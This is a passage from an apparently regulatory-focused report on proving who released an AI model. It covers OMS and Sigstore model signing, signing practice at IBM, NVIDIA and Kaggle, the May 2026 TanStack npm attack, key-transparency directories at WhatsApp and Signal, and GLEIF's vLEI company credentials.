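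So members have to endorse the company's key, and they need evidence that the person presenting it has the company's authority. A director's entry in the company register is good evidence, and so are the credentials that some official schemes issue to companies and their officers. Larkfield should send two people and split the identity key between them, so that neither can use it alone after leaving the company.

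A regulator that attends the meeting can pin all 30 keys that day and has little need for the endorsements. The endorsements are more useful to people who weren't there, such as a foreign regulator or a hospital that wants to run Larkfield's model. They also help when a key is lost. If a fire destroys Larkfield's identity key and its backups, Larkfield needs a new key, and nothing connects it to the old one. A regulator that had pinned the old key would be right to suspect the new one. But at least five members could meet or phone people they already know at Larkfield and endorse the new key within a few days. An impostor would have to fool five members separately, while the real Larkfield could object.

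## Signed models under the OpenSSF standard, and an attack on the same method

Larkfield can lose its identity key in a fire only because that key has to last for years. Sigstore, the signing service that Google recommends for AI models, makes a new key for each signature and then discards it, so no key remains for a fire to destroy or a thief to copy later. The signer's lasting identity is instead an account, such as an email address, and verifiers have to know that the account belongs to the right company.

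Sigstore is one of several signing options in OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), the Open Source Security Foundation's format for signing models. Programmers have been signing ordinary software with Sigstore for longer, and in May 2026 attackers used it to put valid signatures on malicious packages.

### One signature for the whole model

An OMS signature is a small file that sits beside the model, so the developer doesn't have to repackage anything. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes three layers:

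1. The manifest lists the path and hash of every file in the release.
2. An envelope holds the manifest together with the signature on it.
3. An outer bundle adds what a verifier needs for the check. This can be a public key, a chain of certificates, or a Sigstore certificate with its log entry.

Signing each file separately would be weaker, because an attacker could mix files from different releases. If somebody paired Larkfield's April weights with its February tokenizer, both signatures would pass, although the model might produce nonsense. A signature on the whole manifest exposes the swap. In a simpler test, Red Hat signed one of IBM's Granite models and deleted a configuration file, and the signature check then failed.

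The format lets the developer sign with any of the following:

- a bare key with no name attached
- a self-signed certificate, in which the developer vouches for its own name
- a certificate from an authority, either a public one or the developer's own
- Sigstore, either the public service or a private copy of it

In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues present this openness as an advantage, because organisations can adopt the format without changing how they manage keys. The same openness means that a valid OMS signature is no evidence of identity until the verifier knows who vouched for the signer. The impostor behind Open-OSS could have made a self-signed certificate in OpenAI's name and used it to produce a well-formed signature file. The signature would have passed if checked against the certificate in that file.

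The verifier therefore has to get the key, the root certificate or the account name from somewhere else. A regulator that required developers to "sign models in the OMS format" would leave out the important question of whom verifiers should trust.

### Signing with an account

With Sigstore, Larkfield would sign a model like this:

1. The signing program makes a fresh key pair.
2. A Larkfield employee logs in to an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub. The provider issues a signed token that confirms which account has logged in. An automated process can get a token too.
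3. The program sends the token and the public key to Sigstore's certificate authority. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to the account.
4. The program signs the manifest.
5. It enters the signature and the certificate in Sigstore's public log and receives a timestamp and proof that the entry is there.
6. It discards the secret key and saves everything else in the signature file.

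The certificate is valid only long enough to sign one model, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. Verifiers can still use it years later because the log entry shows that Larkfield signed while the certificate was valid. A trusted timestamp serves the same purpose for Windows programs.

An insider who can log in to the account used for signing can sign anything, and the transparency log only makes the signature visible. Sigstore nevertheless argues that the log means a rogue insider "cannot release new models" as if the company had signed them.

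The log is public, so the developer's account name becomes public too. That is a good reason to sign with a shared company address instead of an employee's own. A shared address also stays with the company when an employee leaves, which solves the problem Larkfield would have if its head of security left.

### IBM's Granite models

When IBM launched its Granite 4.0 models, it announced that it had signed all their checkpoints on Hugging Face. IBM tells users to download the model, install a particular version of the checking tool and run it with the email address Granite.Preview@ibm.com and the web address of IBM's own login service. The verifier has to know both addresses beforehand.

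The tool needs both the email address and the identity provider. Without the address, it would have to accept a signature from anybody with an account at that provider. It needs the provider because a careless one might not confirm that customers own the addresses they enter. An impostor could then log in there as Granite.Preview@ibm.com and get a genuine Sigstore certificate, but the check would fail because the certificate also records which provider vouched for the address.

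IBM runs the login service itself, so no outside provider has to confirm who works on Granite. This seems sensible, since IBM knows best who controls its accounts. But an intruder who took over the login service could sign as Granite without stealing a password.

A user who reads the instructions on IBM's website relies on the site's web certificate and on knowing that ibm.com is IBM's domain, but a model card provides much less evidence that the instructions come from IBM. The Privacy Filter counterfeiters copied OpenAI's card and changed only the instructions. If somebody did the same with Granite and replaced the expected address with one they control, the tool would report success.

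Simon Josefsson made a related complaint in the same mailing-list thread as Verbücheln. He thought PGP's problems with distributing keys might be so visible because PGP at least tries to distribute them, whereas newer signing tools no longer try. This criticism mostly applies to Sigstore, which ties a key to an account but leaves users to find out which account is right. Still, people can recognise an address at ibm.com far more easily than a 40-character fingerprint, and the address can stay the same for years while the keys change.

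IBM labels the feature experimental, and the instructions contain two inconsistencies. The address appears once in lower case and once with capitals, and the text refers to version 1.0.1 of the tool while the command installs 1.1.1. Neither mistake helps an attacker, but software that treats capital and lower-case letters as different might reject a genuine model if a user copied the wrong form of the address.

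The instructions also warn users to make sure they haven't added, removed or changed any files, apart from git's own records, so the check seems to fail on extra files as well as altered ones. Such a check would have caught an impostor who copied a signed model and added a malicious script.

### NVIDIA and other signers

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It uses the same format as IBM but a different source of trust. Users download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate from NVIDIA, then check the signature against the certificate. They don't need an account name or an identity provider.

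This is simpler for users, but NVIDIA has to protect a signing key for as long as its certificate is in use. If someone stole the key, no public log would show what they signed with it, because the verifier checks only the certificate. An attacker who took over NVIDIA's download servers could also replace the model, signature and certificate together. A user who had saved the certificate earlier would notice the change, so it is worth pinning the certificate instead of downloading it each time.

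NVIDIA illustrates its "Signed" badge with a page for Llama 3.1, which Meta developed. The badge shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but not that Meta has checked it. A user may be happy to trust NVIDIA's copy, but a regulator that wanted evidence of what Meta had released would need Meta's signature.

NVIDIA signs a model after training, optimising and packaging it, just before publication. Google (2025) recommends signing during training and checking the signature at every later step. Signing late leaves more time for somebody to tamper with the weights before they are signed, but NVIDIA's signature covers exactly the files users receive.

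Cohere signs all its Command models on Hugging Face, according to its *Securing AI supply chains* (2025). Other companies may sign their models without announcing it, but nobody seems to have published a count of OMS signatures to compare with the older figures for signed commits.

Most users will never run a checking tool, so it matters whether hosting sites do it for them. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, recommend checking a model's signature whenever somebody uploads it to a hosting site, chooses it for an application or trains a new model from it. Google tried this on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. Kaggle acted as the identity provider, signed each model during upload with the uploader's Kaggle account, checked the signature and displayed the result. Hugging Face doesn't seem to have announced anything similar, and IBM's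 instructions leave the check to the user.

A Kaggle signature ties a model only to a Kaggle account, so OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) goes too far when it claims that with this system users no longer have to guess whether a model came from "Meta" or from a spoofed account. For the claim to hold, Kaggle would have to check which company owns each account. The signature would then let anyone who downloaded the model from elsewhere rely on that check.

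### The cost of hashing

The verifier has to hash the whole model, no matter who vouches for the signer. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL, an old model with 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. At four bytes per parameter, the model is 6.4 gigabytes, so the slowest hash function processes about a quarter of a gigabyte per second. At that speed, a one-terabyte model would take more than an hour. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Intel Labs) gives a consistent figure of "several minutes" for 100 gigabytes.

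A regulator that checks a checkpoint only once can wait an hour. It can probably finish sooner by hashing several files at once, since developers usually split large models into multiple files. Red Hat mentions that Hugging Face recommends files of about 20 gigabytes, so a one-terabyte model would have about 50 files.

The delay matters more to a company that wants to check a model every time it loads it. Gan and Ghodsi recommend these checks because insiders can alter stored models, and they mention an intern who sabotaged models at ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Each step of a hash function such as SHA-256 needs the result of the step before, so extra processors don't speed up the hashing of a single file.

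Gan and Ghodsi hash the model on the GPU, which can do thousands of small calculations at once. They cut the model into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hash the blocks in parallel and combine the results in pairs, as a certificate log does with its entries. GPT2-XL would have about 781,000 blocks, which 20 rounds of pairing would reduce to one hash. The method that was usually fastest was 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on an ordinary processor. The gain was smallest for SHA-256 because modern processors have special instructions for computing it.

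Hashing on the GPU has a security benefit too. If the main processor checks the file and then passes it to the GPU, somebody might alter the data in between, as the Intel paper points out. Hashing the data once it is in the GPU's memory reduces that risk.

The largest model Gan and Ghodsi tested was GPT2-XL, which is tiny by current standards. A hash built from blocks also differs from the plain SHA-256 hash of the same file, so the developer has to put the right kind in the manifest. A compromised computer could report that the check had passed without running it. The Intel researchers hope that future hardware will prove that the check ran, but their system doesn't do so yet. Faster hashing also doesn't help identify the signer, and Gan and Ghodsi rely on Sigstore for that.

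### TanStack, May 2026

TanStack is a collection of open-source libraries for building web applications. One of its packages has more than 12 million downloads a week, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. TanStack uses an automated workflow on GitHub to publish its packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages.

Nobody at TanStack has to log in for a release. GitHub acts as the identity provider for the workflow and gives it a token. The workflow can use the token to publish on npm and to get a Sigstore certificate that names the code repository and the workflow instead of a person. The result is a signed *attestation*, a statement of which build system made the package and from which source.

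On May 11, 2026, an attacker took over this process without stealing a password or changing the workflow. TanStack's own account, by Tanner Linsley, is available as traeai's *Postmortem*. In outline, the attack went like this:

1. An outsider proposed a change to TanStack's code. An automated check ran the proposed code before any maintainer had approved it.
2. The code planted hostile files in a store of downloaded packages that the release workflow also used. The outsider withdrew the proposal about 40 minutes after opening it, but the files stayed.
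3. Almost eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated change, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the hostile files, and they took GitHub's token from the computer's memory.
4. The hostile code used the token to publish directly on npm. Within six minutes, two runs of the workflow had released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages.

The malware stole passwords and keys from anyone who installed it, including the two OpenAI employees whose devices gave intruders access to signing certificates. Every package that carried it had a valid attestation naming TanStack's real repository and workflow.

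An outside researcher reported the attack about 20 minutes after the packages appeared, according to Linsley, although the times in the same account suggest 25 to 30. TanStack had no alert for its own releases, and it couldn't withdraw most of the packages itself once it learned of the attack. npm doesn't let maintainers remove a package that others depend on, so TanStack had to wait for npm's staff.

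The malware broke the workflow's tests, so the workflow skipped its normal publishing step and both runs failed, which made the attack easy to notice. TanStack acknowledged that a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours, as InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) also reports.

GitHub had been warning about this kind of automated check since 2021, according to *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (2026), and attackers had already used a very similar method against Ultralytics, which makes computer-vision models. heise online's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack has since removed the dangerous check and switched off the shared stores.

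### Mistral's packages

The malware also looked for other packages that its victims maintained and tried to republish them with the same malicious code. Within hours, the campaign reached Mistral, a French AI developer. Mistral (2026) traced the incident to a developer's device and found no effect on its infrastructure.

The packages were software for using Mistral's models, not the models themselves. Nine malicious versions appeared on npm, starting at 22:45 UTC on May 11, according to GitLab's *Broken dropper in @mistralai/mistralai, @mistralai/mistralai-azure, @mistralai/mistralai-gcp* (2026). They did nothing, because the attacker's code referred to a missing file. A tenth, for Python, did work, and collected passwords and keys on Linux computers as soon as a program loaded it. All ten were gone within a few hours.

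An attestation might have been more useful here than at TanStack, because the attack seems to have come through a developer's device and not a release workflow. If Mistral always published from one workflow, users who required an attestation from that workflow could have rejected anything published directly from the device. Mistral doesn't say whether its genuine packages had attestations.

The Python case also shows a risk for people who check model signatures, because the OMS checking tool is a Python package from the same registry. A malicious version could report every signature as valid. NVIDIA advises users to compare the tool's hash with a known value before installing it, and a regulator should do the same.

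### SLSA's reply

The security company StepSecurity said the malicious packages had valid attestations at "SLSA Build Level 3", and several reports repeated this. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of graded standards for build systems, and Level 3 is a strict grade. If StepSecurity was right, an attacker had defeated one of the strongest protections available.

SLSA replied that the signatures were valid and the attestations accurate, but the build system didn't meet Level 3. npm's built-in attestations reach only Level 2, where a hosted build system makes the package and signs the attestation. This stops an impostor from claiming that its package came from TanStack's repository. Level 3 also requires isolation, meaning that a build must not be able to plant files in a cache that another build uses, change another build's environment, or access the build system's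 secrets. The attack depended on breaking these rules, so a Level 3 system would have stopped it.

SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but the technical claim looks right. Linsley also describes a chain of three weaknesses and says each was necessary. The planted files were the only link between the outsider's proposal and the release workflow, so without them the attacker would have needed another way to reach that workflow.

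The attestations accurately recorded that the packages came out of TanStack's release workflow, but most readers would take that to mean that the workflow had built and published them in the normal way, which was false. The Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy* says of badly secured workflows in general that the attestation "just faithfully records a compromised build".

Verifiers also can't easily tell which level they are getting. An attestation names the build system, and the verifier has to know how well that system isolates its builds. Even StepSecurity, which specialises in securing these workflows, seems to have got the level wrong. A regulator would need a list of properly tested build systems, and would have to decide whose tests to accept.

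A better policy for checking attestations would not have caught this attack either, because a user who required TanStack's usual build system, repository and workflow would still have accepted all 84 packages. The SLSA project acknowledges this and suggests watching for packages published by workflow runs that ended in failure. That would have caught this attack, but only because the attacker broke the tests and so made the run fail.

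Even SLSA Level 3 wouldn't help if a maintainer approved hostile code, as could easily have happened with Jia Tan at XZ. The build system would isolate the build and produce an accurate attestation for a backdoor. On GitHub, developers reach Level 3 by using a shared workflow they don't control, so they have to trust whoever does. SLSA acknowledges that this moves trust rather than removing it.

SLSA's best defense against a compromised build system is to have an independent party rebuild the package from the same source and compare the two. This works for many ordinary programs but is poorly suited to AI models, because retraining a large model is very expensive, and random steps and hardware differences can change the result. Rebuilding compressed copies is more promising, as Liu and Tsai's reproductions showed. A regulator could therefore ask for an independent rebuild of a compressed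 copy, but would have to rely on the developer's own controls for the original weights.

### Accounts, workflows and the parties behind them

| Example | What the signature is tied to | Who could produce a false one |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's Granite models | An email account at IBM | IBM's login service, Sigstore's authority, or anyone who gets into the account |
| NVIDIA's catalogue | A certificate on NVIDIA's website | Anyone who has NVIDIA's signing key or can replace the certificate |
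| Kaggle's trial | A Kaggle account | Kaggle, Sigstore's authority, or anyone who gets into the account |
| TanStack's packages | A release workflow on GitHub | GitHub, Sigstore's authority, or anyone whose code runs in the workflow |

None of these signatures names a registered company. A regulator that wanted to rely on IBM's signatures would have to ask IBM once, perhaps by phone, which address and login service it uses, and keep the answer on file. The regulator would then be pinning an account instead of a key, which is more convenient because IBM can sign for years without sending anything new. But the regulator would also have to trust IBM's login service and Sigstore's certificate authority each time it relied on a signature.

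The public log limits what a dishonest provider or authority can do undetected, much as public logs do for web certificates, provided that verifiers reject any signature without proof of a log entry.

TanStack's attackers used the correct workflow, so their log entries would have looked genuine to anyone who checked only the name. To spot them, TanStack would have had to compare the log with a list of its planned releases. That might be tedious for a busy software project, but a developer that releases a few models a year could treat any entry outside a release day as an emergency.

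The log also helps with the clean-up. There is no long-lived certificate to revoke, and the 84 false attestations will probably always pass the mathematical check, but each log entry includes a signature on particular files. After a similar attack, Larkfield could find the entries under its name that it didn't make and publish a list of hashes to reject. The owner of a stolen key usually can't do this, because the thief can sign any number of files in private. Verifiers would still have to fetch Larkfield's list.

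Larkfield also has to choose whether to tie its signatures to a workflow or to an account that people use. Sigstore's developers hope that training software will eventually sign a model automatically whenever it saves one. This would be convenient and would protect the model from the moment it is saved, but it would also let any hostile code in the training process sign as Larkfield, much as hostile code in TanStack's workflow signed as TanStack. Linsley regretted that nobody had to review each release before the workflow could publish it.

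Since an OMS signature is a separate file, Larkfield could publish two for the same model. The training system would make one automatically, and a release officer would make the other on a different computer, with a different identity provider, after checking the hashes independently. If verifiers required both, an attacker who had taken over only the workflow, or only the officer's account, could not release a model in Larkfield's name.

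## Key directories that users can check: WhatsApp, Signal and the IETF draft

Anyone who checks IBM's Granite models has to learn from IBM which account signs them. With a shared directory of developers' current keys, verifiers wouldn't have to get this information from each company separately, but whoever ran the directory could list a false key. Messaging companies have the same problem with billions of keys, and since 2023 several have adopted *key transparency*, which puts the directory in a transparency log so that people can monitor their own entries.

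### The company in the middle

Apps such as WhatsApp and Signal encrypt messages so that only the recipient can read them. When Lena starts a chat with Omar, her app looks up the public key for his phone number on the company's server. An intruder who has taken over the server can send her their own key instead. The intruder can then read each of Lena's messages, encrypt it again with Omar's real key and pass it on without either of them noticing.

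Users could detect a false key by meeting and comparing a long number on their phones, but hardly anyone does, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says you are*. They would also have to compare again whenever one of them gets a new phone. On Messenger, each device a person logs in on has its own key, according to Meta's *Key transparency comes to Messenger* (2025).

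CONIKS, a design published in 2015, introduced key transparency. Later papers made it fast enough for very large services, and WhatsApp, iMessage and the email service Proton all launched logs in 2023, according to a timeline in *Auditing Key Transparency* by Galicer, Meunier and Lewi.

### Search, update and monitor

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is drafting a common version. McMillion (2026), in *Key Transparency Architecture*, describes a database that stores numbered versions of the key for each name. Users can do three things with it:

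1. **Search.** Lena's app asks for Omar's newest key. The server returns the key and a proof that it carried out the search correctly.
2. **Update.** Omar's app enters a new key, and the server returns a proof that the key is in the log.
3. **Monitor.** Omar's app checks regularly, in the background, that nobody has changed his entry without his knowledge and that earlier entries are still there.

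Key directories improve on web certificate logs mainly by being easier to search. A monitor has to download a whole certificate log to find one domain's entries, whereas a key directory keeps an index sorted by name alongside its log. Whenever the index changes, the server adds the index's new root hash to the log, so there is a dated record of every past index.

Suppose the log has eight entries and Omar's key arrived with the fifth. Lena's app looks for Omar in the index as it stood after the fourth entry and doesn't find him. It finds him in the sixth index and then in the fifth, so his key must have arrived with the fifth entry. In a log with a billion entries, this method needs at most 30 steps, according to *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*, Signal's announcement of its system (Yen, 2026). Omar's app follows the same steps when it monitors his entry, so it checks the records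 that Lena's app relied on. Real directories also track version numbers, because people change their keys.

The IETF design also adds each new key to the log immediately, while certificate logs allow a delay of up to a day. Unlike certificate logs, it can hide its contents. The server replaces each name with a scrambled value that only it can compute, and the log holds a sealed commitment to each key, which the server opens only for people allowed to look up that user. The server can also add fake entries to hide how many users it has.

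If only Omar's app monitored the log, an intruder could add a false key, wait for Lena to fetch it, and remove it before Omar's app next looked. So if Lena's app receives a very new key, it has to check later that the entry is still there. Either Omar's app finds the false entry, or Lena's app finds that it has been removed. These checks detect the attack only after it happens, when Lena may already have sent something she regrets.

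### Two versions of the log

These checks assume that Lena and Omar see the same log. A dishonest server could fork the log, showing Omar a version with his real key and Lena a version with a false one, and all the proofs would pass in both.

The IETF design makes it hard for a server to end a fork. Each app stores the version it receives and requires proof that every later version extends it. Once the server has shown Lena the false version, it has to keep showing her that version for as long as she uses the service. Anyone who obtains the signed root hashes of both versions can prove that the server cheated. McMillion describes three ways to find the mismatch.

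The first is an outside auditor, which follows every change and signs only one history. Apps reject a root hash that doesn't have a recent signature from the auditor. This works if the auditor doesn't collude with the server. A service can have several auditors, but it must require signatures from a majority of them. Suppose there are four and any two signatures are enough. The server could show Omar's version to two auditors and Lena's to the other two, and all four could honestly sign what they saw. If each version needed three signatures, at least two auditors would have to sign both.

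An app can also ask for the root hash again over a channel that hides who is asking. A server operator who shows different users different versions then has to guess which one to send. If each guess has a 50% chance of being right, the chance of passing ten checks is 1 in 1,024. This works only if the channel is anonymous and enough people use it that the operator can't guess who is asking.

Finally, users can compare root hashes with one another, for example by scanning a code. These comparisons have to connect all users, at least indirectly. If a group of friends never compares hashes with anyone outside the group, the server can give that group its own version of the log.

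Comparing hashes inside the messaging app is hard because the messages pass through the server, which may be dishonest. Users could sign the hashes they exchange, but they would need one another's correct keys to check the signatures, and distributing those keys is the original problem. *Fortress* (Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh, October 2026) tries to avoid this circularity by using people's contacts.

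In Kucherenko and colleagues' design, a user who loses her phone and makes a new key meets one contact in person. Her other contacts accept the new key only when a majority of the people around her in the network have confirmed it in signed messages. The researchers rejected chains of endorsements like those in PGP, because one compromised person in a chain could vouch for a false key, which could then be used to vouch for more. They proved that in each round either all users get the same data or an honest user gets public proof of cheating, as long as the server hasn't compromised people too close together in the network. But the proof assumes that every user is online in every round, and they say the protocol is not ready to deploy.

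### What the messaging companies use

WhatsApp launched its directory in April 2023. Meta (2023) presented it as an addition to scanning codes, which is impractical in large groups. The internet company Cloudflare has audited the directory since September 2024. According to Meunier and Galicer's *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*, Cloudflare signs each new version of the directory only once, which rules out a second version with the same number. It then confirms, more slowly, that WhatsApp built the new version correctly from the old one. Cloudflare sees only hashes, and anyone can download the proofs and repeat the check.

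WhatsApp's log is supposed to publish a new version every 30 seconds. When it failed to do so, updates accumulated until the proofs were six times their usual size. This was more than Cloudflare had provided for, and Cloudflare had to stop signing temporarily. Galicer and colleagues reported no sign that either company's system had been corrupted. They thought there were few auditors because the technology was new, the designs were incompatible and the large logs took substantial resources to check.

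In November 2025, Meta extended the system to Messenger. The Messenger directory was already publishing hundreds of thousands of new keys about every two minutes, and Cloudflare audits it too.

Signal followed on August 11, 2026. Its app checks the user's own entry automatically, but to check a contact, the user must tap a button and have the contact's phone number. Yen names two auditors, Cloudflare and the security company Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits (2026) also counts one that Signal runs itself, and says the app requires signatures from all three. Signal's own auditor adds little protection against somebody who has taken over Signal, so the two outside auditors matter most. Trail of Bits wrote its auditing software from scratch and does the work unpaid.

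The Next Web raises the concern that Cloudflare now audits both WhatsApp and Signal. The concern is reasonable for WhatsApp, but Cloudflare couldn't make Signal's users accept a forked log unless Trail of Bits also signed it.

However, Signal's auditors may lag behind the log. The app accepts a root hash if all three auditors have endorsed its history within the past seven days, so a malicious server could maintain a fork for up to a week before users saw warnings.

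Apple's *Advancing iMessage security* describes a different approach, in which devices check the log themselves and put root hashes into the encrypted part of a small share of messages so that other people's devices can compare them. When Apple announced the system in 2023, it had only an internal auditor and promised to say more about public auditing in 2024. One difficulty was the size of the log, which receives more than two billion entries a week, about as many as the largest certificate logs had collected in four years. Judging by Apple's *If you get an alert from iMessage Contact Key Verification*, users still have to turn the feature on.

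The IETF's standard is unfinished, so a regulator that wanted to require it in a rule would have to wait. The architecture document had passed the working group's last call by March 2026 (IETF, 2026). The detailed design, *Key Transparency Protocol* (McMillion and Linker, 2026), was revised on November 2 but was still a working-group draft. Signal built its system from an earlier draft and made its own changes. Mathematical verification of the protocol is also incomplete. In March, *Key Transparency Verification Update* (Linker, 2026) reported a proof for a simplified search in which everyone queries the same version of the log.

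### A false key for Larkfield, hour by hour

Suppose a directory lists the current signing key of each AI developer and publishes any changes on the hour. Larkfield, one of the developers, checks its entry every morning at nine. A university runs a monitor that copies the list every hour. On Monday at ten, an intruder at the directory company replaces Larkfield's key with a false one, then uploads a tampered Larkfield model, with a signature that matches the false key, to a popular download site.

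| Hours since the false entry | Larkfield | The university's monitor | A hospital that wants the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Finds only its own key | Finds no changes | Has not started |
| 0 | Sees nothing until tomorrow's check | Copies the list and emails Larkfield about a new key | Has not started |
| ½ | Has not read the email | Waits for an answer | Looks up the key, gets the false one with a valid proof, and accepts the model |
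| 18 | Still has not read the email | Still can't tell whether the key is genuine | Is running the tampered model |
| 23 | Finds the false key and warns the directory, regulators and the public | Records Larkfield's warning | Learns of the problem if it sees the warning |
| 24 | Enters its real key again | Copies the correction | Checks the entry again and finds that the key has changed |

The counterfeit of OpenAI's Privacy Filter reached first place on Hugging Face in under 18 hours. It didn't need a false key, so a directory alone would not have exposed it, but it shows how quickly a fake can spread. Larkfield's daily check came five hours past that 18-hour mark. If intruders struck at random times, a daily check would come within 18 hours of the intrusion in 75% of cases. But an intruder who knew Larkfield's routine would strike just after the nine o'clock check and have nearly a full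 day before the next one.

An hourly check could have prevented more than nine-tenths of the counterfeit's downloads if they were spread evenly over those 18 hours, and a larger share if most came near the end.

In the example, the monitor detected the change at once, but the delay came from an unread email. Larkfield should send these alerts to whoever is on call. On WhatsApp, a changed key usually means somebody has a new phone, and users would soon ignore warnings about it. A developer might change its key once a year, on a planned date, so any other change justifies waking somebody up.

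Verifiers can also protect themselves by refusing any key that has been in the directory for less than 48 hours. Larkfield, which checks the directory daily, would then see a false key at least 24 hours before anyone accepted it. McMillion suggests a similar rule for apps that can't be relied on to remember what they have seen, such as web pages. The rule would suit businesses that start a new cloud computer for each job, because that computer has no earlier root hash to compare with the current one.

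The drawback is that if Larkfield really had to replace a stolen key, nobody would accept the new one for two days. To avoid that wait, it could enter a spare key in the directory in advance and keep the secret half offline.

If the intruder forks the log and shows the false key only to the hospital, Larkfield and the university will see the genuine list at every check. The hospital would need an auditor's signature to detect the fork, and a limit like Signal's would give the intruder up to seven days, more than nine times as long as the counterfeit took. McMillion warns that a messaging service can slow down badly if an auditor has to approve changes before they are published. A directory that changes about once a week doesn't have that problem, so its auditors could sign every change before publication and verifiers could reject anything unsigned.

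### A list short enough to copy

A few dozen companies that want people to know their keys don't need scrambled names, sealed commitments or fake entries. If 40 developers each changed their keys twice a year for ten years, the directory would have 800 entries. At 500 bytes each, the full history would take up 400 kilobytes, less than many photographs. Every regulator, auditor and hospital could keep a copy and check all of it, without search proofs.

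Building such a directory would take little code. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda added a transparency log to a small public directory of encryption keys in under 500 lines. A list of companies could leave out the privacy protections that Valsorda included for users.

An open list also lets Larkfield look for names that resemble its own. In a directory with scrambled names, users can look up only exact names, so Larkfield would have to guess variants such as "Larkfield Labs" or "Larkfield-OSS" and check each one. One person could read a plain-text list of 40 names in a minute.

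Regulators could compare root hashes by email, as they could with web certificates. This would avoid the circularity that Kucherenko and colleagues had to break. The comparison would have to include all the regulators, because if European regulators and American states each compared only among themselves, the directory could show the two groups different lists. One email a day between the groups would prevent that. Anonymous queries would work less well than on WhatsApp, because if only a dozen organisations use the directory, the operator may be able to guess from the time of day who is asking.

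The directory also has to list keys under the names that verifiers use. McMillion gives the example of a messaging service that logs keys under internal account numbers while users search by username. If the log doesn't cover the link between usernames and account numbers, the service can link a username to the wrong account and every proof will still pass. An AI developer's entry should therefore give its domain and its number in a named company register, and verifiers' software should display both.

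### Who gets the first entry

If a stranger registers Larkfield's name before Larkfield does, the log will preserve the mistake. The stranger's key is the first version, nobody has changed it since, and everyone sees the same key. Auditors would sign the log, because they check only that the directory company built it correctly. Yen says auditors can't verify whether an entry is accurate.

If a directory of AI developers had opened in the summer of 2015, before OpenAI existed, Guy Ravine could have truthfully entered his key under open.ai, and perhaps under the name "Open AI" too. OpenAI could later have checked the log every hour without finding any unauthorised changes.

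Signal has the same limit. Its system confirms that a key belongs to a phone number or username, but not who controls that number or username, so somebody who takes over Omar's whole account can enter a new key that passes every check. Omar's friends may notice that he sounds odd, but a regulator that has never dealt with Larkfield couldn't spot an impostor that way.

Somebody has to check a company's documents before adding its first entry to the directory, and for that entry the checker acts much like a certificate authority. The directory could limit the risk by publishing the evidence beside the key, so that others can repeat the check. It could also publish each proposed entry a month in advance, much as Hardeman suggested for company certificates after the Stripe affair. With only a few dozen developers, competitors and regulators might read the proposals. An objection would make a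 dispute public, but somebody would still have to decide who was right.

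## Credentials for companies: the verifiable LEI and European electronic seals

Two systems that serve companies of every kind already do the document checks that a directory of developers' keys would need. The *verifiable LEI* (vLEI) grew out of a numbering system for financial regulators, and *qualified electronic seals* come from European Union law. Both tie a key to a registered company rather than to an account or a domain.

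The vLEI also covers the signer's authority. XBRL International's *GLEIF makes the case for verifiable identity in digital documents* (2026) points out that an ordinary PDF signature reveals little about which company issued the document or whether the signer had the right to sign for that company.

### A number for each company

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that identifies a company. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) in Basel runs the system and accredits the organisations that issue the codes. The LEI was created after the global financial crisis, when regulators wanted a standard way to identify companies, according to GLEIF's *verifiable LEI (vLEI) Ecosystem Governance Framework Primary Document* (2026).

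GLEIF's own LEI is 506700GE1G29325QX363. The first four characters identify the organisation that issued the code, the next 14 identify the company, and the last two are check digits. Anyone can test a code by replacing each letter with a number, from 10 for A to 35 for Z, and dividing the result by 97. GLEIF's code becomes 5067001614116293252633363, which leaves a remainder of 1, as every correct LEI does. Mistyping the last digit as 4 would change the remainder to 2.

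This test catches typing mistakes, but anyone can invent a code that passes. A verifier therefore has to look the code up in GLEIF's free public database, which gives the company's legal name, address and number in the local company register. An impostor could still copy Larkfield's real LEI into a fake system card, so the vLEI adds keys.

### From GLEIF to the person who signs

The vLEI is a chain of signed credentials:

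1. GLEIF approves an issuer, reviews it every year and gives it a credential.
2. The issuer checks Larkfield and gives it a credential that contains its LEI.
3. Larkfield authorises a credential for a particular person in a stated role, such as chief executive. The issuer checks the person and the role, then issues it.
4. That person signs a document, and a verifier follows the credentials back to GLEIF.

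The second step involves the most checking. Under GLEIF's *Legal Entity vLEI Credential Framework* (2026), the issuer first confirms that the officer arranging the contract is authorized to sign for Larkfield. The officer then appoints representatives, normally at least three if the company has enough suitable people. Each representative proves their identity with documents or a national digital identity such as Singapore's SingPass.

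The issuer then meets the representatives on a live video call, checks their identity credentials by hand and sends a challenge message made for that session. Each representative signs it, which shows that the person on the call controls the key. Two of the issuer's employees must sign the finished credential.

GLEIF bans video filters and avatars on these calls, but an impostor with a convincing deepfake would ignore the ban. It helps only if the issuer's employee notices the deepfake, so the document check probably matters more.

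If Larkfield has two or more representatives, at least two have to sign for the company. A company with a single employee needs only one signature.

### Checking a role

For the third step, GLEIF's *Legal Entity Official Organizational Role vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) requires the issuer to confirm the person's name and role in an official public source, such as a company register. If the issuer can't do so, Larkfield may supply certified or notarised documents, such as board minutes. The issuer can't rely on pages from Larkfield's own website.

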